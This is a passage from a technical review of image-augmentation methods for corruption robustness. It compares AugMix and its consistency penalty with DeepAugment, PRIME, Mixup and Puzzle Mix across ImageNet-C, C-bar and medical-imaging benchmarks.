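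The number of remaining errors can't explain the other results of Siedel and colleagues. Their CIFAR-100-C error was close to the levels at which NoisyMix and PRIME still gained about three points from the JSD, and Tiny ImageNet had the most errors of all. Consistency might not fix the remaining errors, for instance because the network already gives matching predictions for all views, but then the penalty would be close to zero and should do little harm.

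#### A network that no longer overfits

Siedel and colleagues observe that their augmentations "essentially" eliminate overfitting. A consistency term is a regulariser, so it may do little for a network that already has difficulty fitting such varied images, and it may use some of the limited capacity the network needs to learn the labels. Doubling the training to 600 passes, without the JSD, did raise accuracy on the 15 standard corruptions of Tiny ImageNet, from 49.3% to 50.2%. The transformer results also fit this explanation, since transformers overfit easily on ImageNet and gained the most from the term.

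Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet does not fit the explanation that the network lacked enough capacity or training time. Either shortage should also have lowered accuracy on clean images, but adding the JSD term raised it slightly. Training a larger network for 600 passes with the term would be a better test.

#### An untuned weight and missing labels

Siedel and colleagues carefully tuned the proportions of synthetic and stylised images, but without the JSD. They list no consistency weight among their training settings and report no search over weights. Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that a poorly chosen weight can make performance worse instead of better. A weight that works for AugMix's mild blends may be too high for stylised images, which look very different from their originals.

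Which views are labelled could matter as much. Siedel and colleagues base their loss on AugMix's. If they also labelled only the clean view, adding the JSD term removed the labels from the most heavily altered images. AugMix's altered views retain much of the clean image, so the penalty can pass the label's information to them. With stronger changes, the network is more likely to make confident but conflicting predictions across views, and the JSD's gradient is then very small. AugMax and DAJAT keep labels on their difficult views, and both benefit from the term. Rerunning the Tiny ImageNet experiment with labels on all three views and several consistency weights would show whether the penalty itself causes the drop in performance.

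## Combining AugMix with other augmentation methods

Several groups have combined all of AugMix, usually including its consistency term, with a second source of altered images. Most of them also tested each method alone, so we can compare the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains.

### Stylised ImageNet

The Stylised ImageNet method trains a network on ordinary ImageNet photographs and stylised copies that look like paintings. The original version put all the weight on copying the style. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues weighted copying the style and preserving the photograph's content equally, which lowered the mCE by 0.6 points. They then trained a ResNet-50 with stylised images, with AugMix and with both. Each of the four group columns below shows the mean normalised error of the corruption types in that group.

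| | Clean error | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | ImageNet-P flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 57.2% |
| Stylised images | 27.2% | 73.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 55.0% |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 37.4% |
| Both | 25.2% | 64.9 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 38.9% |

Stylised images alone lowered the mCE by 7.3 points, and AugMix alone lowered it by 12.2. Together they lowered it by 15.7, more than either method alone but less than the sum of their separate reductions, 19.5. The paper's text gives the combined mCE as 64.1, but the 15 errors in its table average 64.9.

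Adding stylised images to AugMix helped with noise, weather and digital corruptions, but hardly at all with blur. The largest improvements, nine points each, were on snow and pixelation, where stylised images alone had also done better than AugMix alone. On zoom blur, however, stylised images alone raised the error from 80 to 82, and adding them to AugMix raised it from 66 to 72.

Error on clean images was 2.8 points higher with the combination than with AugMix alone and 1.3 points higher than with standard training. The network's predictions were also slightly less stable than with AugMix alone, mainly because they changed more often when the image zoomed or changed scale. Training on stylised images without AugMix had the same effect on those two perturbations, so this looks like a weakness of stylised training that AugMix doesn't fix.

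### How DeepAugment distorts images

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment along with ImageNet-R. DeepAugment passes an image through an image-to-image network while randomly altering the network. It may set weights to zero, reverse their signs or transpose them, and it also alters the signals between layers. The output usually still shows the same object, but with odd colours, smears or textures. Hendrycks and colleagues used two networks: CAE, which compresses and reconstructs images, and EDSR, which increases their resolution.

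A toy network with two parts shows why small changes to the weights can distort a whole image. It rebuilds each pixel as the average of its three-pixel neighbourhood plus the remaining detail. In a row with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the two middle pixels have local averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and details of −0.2 and +0.2.

| Change to the weight on the detail | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
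| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | Original edge |
| Set to zero | 0.4 | 0.6 | Blurred edge |
| Sign reversed | 0.6 | 0.4 | Edge reversed |

The same change acts on every edge in the image, so the distortion depends on the image's content. A real network has many layers and filters, and changing several of them produces far more complicated effects.

Hendrycks and colleagues' pseudocode makes new changes to the weights for about one image in 20 and to the signals for every image. The distortions do not require a trained network. A variant called Noise2Net, which passes images through a small network with random weights, had an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for ordinary DeepAugment. Using all three networks reduced the error to 56.0%.

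Ordinary DeepAugment runs each training image through CAE and EDSR once and saves the results. The classifier then trains on the original images and both distorted copies of each. Researchers still share these copies as ready-made files. One part of such a set, *ImageNet_CAE_preprocessed_part2* (2026), takes up 31 GB.

DeepAugment's saved copies are easy to combine with AugMix. Each time an image comes up in training, AugMix can build new views from the original or either of the two distorted copies, which adds variety to DeepAugment's fixed distortions. The JSD compares a distorted copy only with AugMix views of that same copy, never with the undistorted original, so the network learns to tolerate DeepAugment's distortions from the labels and not from the consistency term.

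### AugMix with DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-50:

| | Clean error | mCE | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 69.0 | 77.5 | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 64.3 | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 57.8% |
| Both | 24.2% | 53.6 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 53.2% |

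AugMix alone lowers mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment alone by 16.3. Together they lower it by 23.1, less than the 27.7 points that the separate gains add up to. The gains overlap most on noise, where they add up to 47.7 points but the combination achieves only 36.7. DeepAugment alone reduces errors on noise so much that AugMix adds little. On blur, each method alone gains 12 to 14 points and the combination gains 24, nearly the full sum.

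AugMix contributes most when the corruption is severe. In the comparison by Modas and colleagues, adding AugMix to DeepAugment raised accuracy by 1.3 points at the lowest severity and by 10.1 points at the highest.

AugMix improves accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.0 percentage points, DeepAugment by 6.1, and the two together by 10.7, close to the sum of the separate gains. The dataset's paintings, toys and embroideries differ from photographs in many ways, and the two methods seem to help with different ones. The combination still misclassifies more than half of the images.

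Combining the two methods reduces error less on real blur than on artificial blur. On the 1,000 naturally blurry photographs in Hendrycks and colleagues' collection, the combination lowered the error by 7.0 points, from 58.7% to 51.7%, while the separate methods lowered it by 4.3 and 4.5 points. On the artificial blurs of ImageNet-C, the combination lowered the plain error by about 20 points. The methods rank similarly on both tests.

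AugMix and DeepAugment each lowered the clean error slightly, but together they raised it 0.3 points above that of standard training. This increase may come from the limited capacity of ResNet-50. On ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many weights, the combination lowered the clean error from 20.7% to 20.1% and the mCE from 66.7 to 44.5. Pretraining the same network on about a billion Instagram photographs, without either method, gave an mCE of 51.7.

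DeepAugment doesn't suit every kind of image, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Street View photographs of shopfronts, DeepAugment raised the error on ordinary test images from 27.2% to 30.5%, while AugMix lowered it to 26.6%. They did not report results for the two methods combined on this task, but someone classifying such images would have reason to leave DeepAugment out.

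#### PRIME instead of AugMix

PRIME, which applies random filters, warps and colour changes, can replace AugMix in the combination with DeepAugment. Modas and colleagues report an mCE of 57.5 for PRIME alone and 51.3 for PRIME with DeepAugment on ImageNet, both without the JSD term. PRIME and DeepAugment separately lower the mCE by 19.2 and 16.3 points, which add up to 35.5, but together they lower it by 25.4. Their gains overlap more than those of AugMix and DeepAugment, as one would expect, since PRIME and DeepAugment both excel at noise.

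When each method is used alone, PRIME's mCE is 7.8 points lower than AugMix's. Adding DeepAugment to both reduces the difference to 2.3 points, so AugMix is almost as good as PRIME in this combination. With DeepAugment, AugMix is also more accurate than PRIME on blur (54.6% against 51.3%).

The missing JSD term probably explains part of that difference, since adding the term raised PRIME's accuracy on blur by about six points on ImageNet-100-C. On that smaller benchmark, both combinations used the term, and the one with AugMix reached 72.7% on blur while the one with PRIME reached 72.1%. The PRIME combination led by 1.8 points overall.

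Combining PRIME with DeepAugment has a similar effect on clean accuracy to the AugMix pair. On ImageNet, PRIME alone raised clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.0% and DeepAugment alone raised it to 76.7%, but together they lowered it to 75.5%. On ImageNet-R, PRIME and DeepAugment each reached 42.2% accuracy alone, and Modas and colleagues report no result for the two together.

### Mixup and Puzzle Mix

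Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, makes networks somewhat more robust by itself. In *AutoMix*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured accuracies on CIFAR-100-C of 51.7% with standard training, 58.1% with Mixup and 66.5% with AugMix. CutMix reached 49.3%, which is lower than standard training.

Mixup combined poorly with AugMix. On CIFAR-10-C, Mixup alone lowered the error of a Wide ResNet by 4.6 percentage points, and AugMix alone lowered it by 15.7 points, to 11.2%. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied AugMix on top of Mixup, the error was 13.3%. This increase of 2.1 points over AugMix alone is about ten times the standard deviation between AugMix runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

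Hendrycks and colleagues suspect "manifold intrusion", in which an altered image no longer belongs to the class on its label. Blending images increases this risk because a mixture of two animals may resemble a third, and AugMix's operations can strengthen the resemblance.

#### Why blending and label preservation can conflict

AugMix relies on each augmented view showing the same thing as the original image. A Mixup image blends two objects, and its label gives the proportion of each. That label still fits an augmented view only if the view preserves both objects in roughly the same proportion.

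AugMix's operations don't guarantee that a mixed image still matches its target. If an image is a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, posterisation or solarisation may wipe out the faint dog while the target still contains 30% dog. AugMix also overlays three altered versions of the image on the original. If the operations shift or rotate them, the result can contain four copies of both animals in different positions, each fainter than before.

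The consistency term adds another risk. Suppose one view blends the cat with the dog and another blends the same cat with a truck, both at 70% to 30%. A network that recognises the contents perfectly predicts these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second view | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The JSD is $0.3 \ln 2 = 0.21$, or 2.5 after multiplying by a consistency weight of 12, and the network incurs this penalty for predicting correctly. NoisyMix avoids the problem by mixing the same pairs in the same proportions for all the views it compares, and there the gains from the JSD and feature mixup did add up.

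It isn't clear which of these mechanisms caused the failure. Training settings could matter too, because Hendrycks and colleagues used a fifth of the usual weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for Mixup.

#### Puzzle Mix on AugMix images

Ordinary Mixup makes both objects transparent, and CutMix may paste over the one object that justifies the label. Puzzle Mix tries to prevent this problem, which Liu and colleagues call a label mismatch. It first estimates which regions matter most for classification, based on how strongly their pixels affect the loss. It then chooses which image supplies each region of the result, and moves important parts within each image so that they stay visible. The label weights each image's class by the share of the area that the image fills.

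*Puzzle Mix* also reports a combination with AugMix. The procedure makes two AugMix images, joins them with Puzzle Mix and trains on the result with the combined label, without the JSD term. These are the errors of a large Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.1% | 49.1% |
| Puzzle Mix | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| AugMix with JSD | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Puzzle Mix on AugMix images, no JSD | 16.5% | 29.9% |

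Combining Puzzle Mix with AugMix's images beat AugMix by 2.3 points on corrupted images and by 4.0 on clean ones. The combination reduced corruption error by 19.2 points, while the separate reductions from Puzzle Mix and AugMix add up to 23.5. That sum is too high for a fair comparison because the AugMix figure includes the JSD and the combination doesn't. In earlier tests with smaller Wide ResNets, the JSD reduced error on CIFAR-100-C by about three to four points. If its effect was the same here, the gains from Puzzle Mix and AugMix's images are close to additive.

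These results don't prove that careful blending made the difference. The failed Mixup experiment trained a smaller network for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, whereas the Puzzle Mix networks trained for 400 passes through CIFAR-100. The order of operations also differed, since Puzzle Mix blended images that AugMix had already altered. Training with ordinary Mixup on AugMix images, with and without the JSD, would narrow down the cause.

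### When a second source helps

On ImageNet-C, every pair of methods gained less than the sum of their separate gains. Some of that shortfall is expected, because two methods can't both correct the same mistake. If one method removes 20% of the errors and another removes 10% of the rest, together they remove 28%, not 30%. The middle column below applies this calculation to each pair. Gains are in points of mCE for ImageNet-C and points of plain error for the other tests.

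| Combination and test | Sum of separate gains | Expected if each removes a fixed share | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix and stylised images, ImageNet-C | 19.5 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment, ImageNet-C | 27.7 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| PRIME and DeepAugment, ImageNet-C | 35.5 | 31.4 | 25.4 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment, ImageNet-R | 11.1 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| AugMix and Puzzle Mix, CIFAR-100-C | 23.5 | 21.2 | 19.2 |
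| AugMix and Mixup, CIFAR-10-C | 20.3 | 17.6 | 13.6 |

Only the combination of AugMix and DeepAugment on ImageNet-R matches the calculation. The other pairs fall short by two to six points, so the methods in each pair must partly correct the same errors.

A second augmentation method should help when it covers distortions that the first handles badly. The results for single corruption types allow a rough test of this. For each pair of methods, the table below splits the corruption types into two groups, those on which the added method alone did better than the existing one and all the others, and gives the average fall in normalised error for each group.

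| Existing method | Added method | Types where the added method is better alone | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Stylised images | 9.0 (2 types) | 2.7 (13 types) |
| AugMix | DeepAugment | 14.7 (10 types) | 5.8 (5 types) |
| DeepAugment | AugMix | 10.8 (5 types) | 4.6 (10 types) |
| DeepAugment with EDSR only | CAE copies | 4.2 (5 types) | 3.8 (10 types) |

The rule works well for the first three pairs. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment, for example, helped most on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast, all of which AugMix handles better than DeepAugment does. But the rule fails for the two halves of DeepAugment. Adding CAE copies to EDSR copies lowered the error on all three types of noise by seven points, even though EDSR copies alone already protected against noise better than CAE copies alone. Two sources may protect against the same corruption in different ways, or a second distorted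 copy may help just by adding variety.

The rule also explains why combining AugMix with DeepAugment barely helped on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for a ResNet-50. The standard network classified 2.2% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% with AugMix, 3.5% with DeepAugment and 3.9% with both. Neither method covers whatever makes these photographs difficult.

Coverage alone can't explain why adding Mixup to AugMix increased the error, since covering only distortions that AugMix already handled should have made no difference. For a combination to help, the combined images must also match their labels, and any views that the consistency term compares should get the same prediction. Siedel and colleagues' networks also lost accuracy on corrupted images when Mixup and CutMix were added to an already strong mix of augmentations, although this may be because the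 networks barely overfitted.

Puzzle Mix is a different kind of exception because it helped without covering many new distortions. Used alone, it lowered the clean error by 5.2 points and the corruption error by 6.6, so most of its benefit came from making the classifier better overall. Adding it to AugMix widened the gap between clean and corrupted error from 11.8 to 13.4 points. Combining AugMix with a method that improves clean accuracy can therefore lower corruption error without making the network less sensitive to corruption.

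## Extra computation, benchmark resemblance and current standing

The JSD term roughly triples the number of images the network processes in each training step, so some of the reported gains could come from extra training rather than from the penalty. The augmentations may also work partly because they resemble the benchmark corruptions.

### The cost of three views

Siedel and colleagues measured how long a Wide ResNet takes for one pass through the training data on a single graphics card:

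| | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 18 s | 33 s |
| NoisyMix (three views, JSD) | 38 s | 89 s |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment (no JSD) | 48 s | 86 s |

NoisyMix takes 2.1 times as long as standard training on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 times as long on Tiny ImageNet. Both factors are below three, presumably because some of the work, such as loading images, doesn't triple. Mintun and colleagues needed about 20 hours on eight graphics processors to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which would become about 54 hours if the factor of 2.7 applied there too. The finished classifier is no slower, because it processes only one view of each test image.

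Modas and colleagues give a much lower figure for AugMix, 1.20 times the standard training time on ImageNet-100, and 1.27 times for PRIME. These times almost certainly exclude the JSD term, though the paper doesn't specify this. If tripling the network's computation added only 20% to the total time, the network would account for just 10% of standard training time, which is implausible for a ResNet-18. Modas and colleagues also left the term out of PRIME on the full ImageNet to save computation, which they would have had little reason to do if it added so little time. The extra 20% for AugMix is probably the time spent making the augmented images.

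The same time could go into longer training instead. Siedel and colleagues doubled the training of NoisyMix and of their own method, which has no consistency term:

| Corruption accuracy | 300 passes | 600 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, own method | 92.4% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C, NoisyMix | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, own method | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, NoisyMix | 40.9% | 41.3% |
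| Tiny ImageNet, own method | 49.3% | 50.2% |

Doubling the training time without the JSD gained 0.9 to 1.9 points. Adding the JSD gained about two to four points in the CIFAR ablations of AugMix and NoisyMix. Extra training could explain much of the JSD's gain, though probably not all of it. The comparison is rough because a network trained on AugMix's milder augmentations may benefit less from longer training.

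Training on Tiny ImageNet for 600 passes takes about 15 hours with NoisyMix and 14 hours with the style-transfer method. The style-transfer method is nine points more accurate, but it needs a million synthetic images, and the 14 hours don't include generating them.

### A fair test of the penalty

These five runs would separate the penalty from the extra computation and from the placement of the labels:

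| Run | Views per step | Labelled views | JSD | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 1 augmented | 1 | no | 100 |
| Longer training | 1 augmented | 1 | no | 300 |
| Three labelled views | 1 clean, 2 augmented | 3 | no | 100 |
| Three labelled views with JSD | 1 clean, 2 augmented | 3 | yes | 100 |
| AugMix loss | 1 clean, 2 augmented | 1 (clean) | yes | 100 |

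All the runs except ordinary augmentation put the same number of images through the network. The difference between three labelled views with and without the JSD is the effect of the penalty. Comparing the AugMix loss with longer training shows whether the method justifies its extra computation. Each run would need its own learning-rate search, and the runs with the JSD would also need a search over consistency weights.

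Two earlier experiments come close to the comparison with three labelled views. In the averaged-loss runs of Botev and colleagues and in DAJAT with separate normalisation, every view was labelled, and adding a consistency term raised clean accuracy by about one point. Consistency therefore helps somewhat at equal computation, but the gain in corruption accuracy could be larger or smaller than the gain in clean accuracy.

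In an experiment without a consistency term, Modas and colleagues saved $k$ PRIME copies of each training image in advance and divided the number of passes over the data by $k+1$ to keep the number of training steps equal. With one saved copy, a ResNet-18 reached 65% on ImageNet-100-C, compared with 60.7% for AugMix with the JSD, which put about three times as many images through the network. With four copies it reached 67.2%, within two points of PRIME with new copies generated throughout training.

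### Training images that resemble the test

A network can train on images that look like the test corruptions even when the corruptions themselves are left out of training. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one AugMix operation at a time, overlaying several randomly altered copies of each image. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of them had trained on. Colour operations didn't help, but geometric operations helped a great deal. Several overlaid, shifted copies of an image look much like a blur.

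To measure this resemblance, they first recorded how each augmentation or corruption changes the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over a set of images. Call this average change $f$. The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 augmentations and the expectation averages over random versions $c$ of the corruption. Only the closest augmentation counts. Suppose the corruption's average change is $(4, 0)$ and three augmentations produce $(0, 3)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(3.5, 0.5)$. The average augmentation is 2.9 away, but the closest is only 0.7 away, so the method counts as similar.

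Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training images contained that noise.

They then trained a network with every possible subset of AugMix's nine operations, 512 in all. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks trained with augmentations closer to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. The correlation was 0.90 for impulse noise, which resembles solarisation because both put bright pixels into the image. It was only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression.

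Another test, run without the JSD, varied how closely AugMix's augmentations resembled the test corruptions. Training on only the 100 or so most similar augmentations beat ordinary AugMix augmentation, by about one point for the best selection. Training on the least similar ones did about five points worse. Resemblance therefore explains part of AugMix's success on this benchmark, but most of its augmentations don't need to resemble a corruption for the method to work.

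#### The C-bar benchmarks

To test how well the gains carry over to other corruptions, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in the original benchmark, at severities that gave an ordinary network about the same average error as that benchmark did. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results. The ImageNet version includes sparkles, checkerboards, wave patterns and several unusual kinds of noise.

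| Error | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 19.4% | 21.0% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | – | – |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 41.0% | 48.3% | – | – |

On the new corruptions, AugMix's improvement over standard training shrinks from 8.9 to 5.3 points on ImageNet and from 15.9 to 11.1 points on CIFAR-10, so 60 to 70% of it remains. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, keeps only 1.1 of its 8.8 points on ImageNet. The new corruptions aren't harder in general, since five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as their design or extra training data, showed no consistent increase in error.

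Nearly half of AugMix's remaining gain on ImageNet comes from one corruption, blue noise, where the error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues think their measure may have failed here, because blue noise is similar in kind to impulse noise. Without blue noise and checkerboards, AugMix's gain falls to 3.1 points. AugMix didn't change the error on sparkles and slightly increased it on plasma and brown noise.

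The AugMix networks in this comparison were probably trained with the JSD penalty, since their 11.1% error on CIFAR-10-C is closer to the 11.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported with the penalty than to the 13.1% without it. Mintun and colleagues give no C-bar results for AugMix without the penalty, so we don't know how much it contributes to the remaining gain.

Siedel and colleagues also tested on C-bar corruptions, probably using AugMix without the JSD:

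| Corruption accuracy | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Tiny ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 70.5% | 48.1% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 86.6% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 58.3% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 74.6% | 80.3% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 30.3% | 38.2% |

On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix leads Mixup and CutMix by ten points, but on the C-bar version they are level. On Tiny ImageNet, the order reverses. Mixup and CutMix also raised clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by 6.3 points, which may explain much of their gain there. Even so, testing only on the original corruptions would greatly overstate AugMix's advantage.

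Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of corruptions for the final test, as researchers do with test images. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are poorly suited to this because they resemble the 15 in the benchmark.

#### How close AugMix and PRIME come to ImageNet-C

Modas and colleagues measured how closely augmented images resemble corrupted ones. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the 75 corrupted versions and 100 augmented versions of each photograph. A separate network, trained without labels to represent images, turned every version into a list of numbers. For each corrupted version, they then found the closest augmented version of the same photograph by cosine distance.

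| Distance (× 10⁻³) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 25.38 | 6.44 |
| AugMix operations, no mixing | 20.57 | 3.56 |
| AugMix | 17.48 | 2.61 |
| PRIME operations, no mixing | 10.61 | 1.88 |
| PRIME | 7.71 | 1.61 |

The clean image's mean distance to the corruptions is 25.38. AugMix reduces this distance by 31% and PRIME reduces it by 70%. Mixing brings both methods closer to the corruptions. The gap between AugMix and PRIME is much smaller at the median, so PRIME's advantage comes largely from corrupted images that AugMix hardly approaches.

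Modas and colleagues suggest that this closeness may explain PRIME's higher accuracy on ImageNet-C. That is plausible, but PRIME could be closer because it covers more distortions of every kind or because it happens to suit this benchmark. Also measuring the distances to the C-bar corruptions would help distinguish between these explanations. The JSD term can't change the distances, which depend only on the images, but it can make the network less sensitive to whatever changes the augmentations contain, including those that resemble the test corruptions.

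### Current rankings and training recipes

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a set of public rankings of robust classifiers. When Siedel and colleagues wrote in December 2025, NoisyMix, which uses the JSD, ranked first for corruptions on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their own method without the JSD term is more accurate on both benchmarks after 600 training passes. The rankings are also a weak guide to current methods, because in May 2026 the latest news on the project's page was still from May 2022. Croce and colleagues had then added a second set of ImageNet corruptions, ImageNet-3DCC, partly because existing networks may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they continued to sort the ImageNet ranking by ImageNet-C.

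More recent ImageNet results come from Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, a different team from the one that compared consistency with labelled augmentation in theory. The corruption columns show mCE, so lower is better:

| | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
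| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

The AugMix score of 72.8 is probably not a fair figure for the full method, whose released network scores 65.3. These networks trained for 90 passes with a standard PyTorch module, and PyTorch's AugMix lacks the JSD and by default includes operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. Even with those operations, AugMix gained slightly more on C-bar than on ImageNet-C here, unlike in the tests by Mintun and colleagues, so how much its gain shrinks on unfamiliar corruptions seems to depend on the implementation and training.

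The modern recipe has no consistency term. It combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix, random erasing, label smoothing and weight averaging, and uses four augmented copies of each image. Training lasts 600 passes at 176 by 176 pixels, which is 62% of the pixels in the usual 224 by 224, so the computation is equivalent to about 370 passes at full resolution. Hendrycks and colleagues specify 180 passes for AugMix with three views of each image, which amounts to 540 passes.

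If the released AugMix network trained for that long, the modern recipe came within 1.2 points of AugMix's mCE with about a third less computation. The modern recipe was also 3.2 points more accurate on clean images. Its mCE fell by more on C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so its robustness doesn't depend on resemblance to the original benchmark. Adding the JSD to this recipe would be a useful experiment, although Mixup and CutMix would have to mix the same image pairs in the same proportions in every view.

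Yang and colleagues propose a method that needs far less computation than a consistency term. Early in training, it checks which filters in the network's first stage respond most similarly to clean and corrupted images. It keeps the more stable half and replaces the others with shuffled and flipped or transposed copies of that half. Each check takes 0.3 seconds, compared with 38 minutes for a pass through ImageNet. On a network trained with AugMix, the method lowered the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C and from 70.3 to 68.3 on ImageNet-3DCC. However, it raised the mCE on C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4 and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

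Larger networks and pretraining can matter as much as the training loss. ConvNeXt-base, a much larger convolutional network, has an mCE of 53.6 with the modern recipe, the same as a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment, and its clean accuracy is eight points higher.

Siedel and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. With no special augmentation it reached 54.6% on the corrupted Tiny ImageNet images, above the 50.5% that a DenseNet without pretraining reached with their full method. Their augmentations raised this to 62.0%, so augmentation still helped after pretraining. The pretrained network had an advantage, since Tiny ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet. The comparison didn't include the JSD penalty, so it can't show whether a pretrained network would still benefit from it.

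### Medical images

Hospitals use different scanners and settings, so a diagnostic classifier may receive images whose contrast differs from that of its training images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested several training methods on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, with five networks per method. One method trained networks on clean images and contrast-altered copies, using labels for both and no consistency term. Another was a version of AugMix with the JSD.

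Martínez-Martínez and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. On X-rays, labelled augmentation and AugMix both handled the change in contrast better than the other methods. On mammograms, labelled augmentation did better than AugMix on high-contrast images, although AugMix used an extra altered view. On ultrasound, labelled augmentation overfitted, so they left it out of the results. The JSD therefore had no consistent advantage over labels. These tests used the same kind of contrast change in training and testing, so they don't measure robustness to unfamiliar changes.

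Two other methods in the study test more clearly where the label should go. Both use the JSD to compare a clean image, an augmented one and an adversarial one, but RobustAugMix puts the label on the clean image, while RTDA, the study's own method, puts it on the adversarial image. Under the strongest attack on the ultrasound classifier, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy and RobustAugMix fell to about 30%. This is consistent with the JSD having a weak gradient when two views confidently disagree. But RobustAugMix did better than RTDA when the contrast of the ultrasound images changed, so the best place for the label depends on which kind of robustness matters more.
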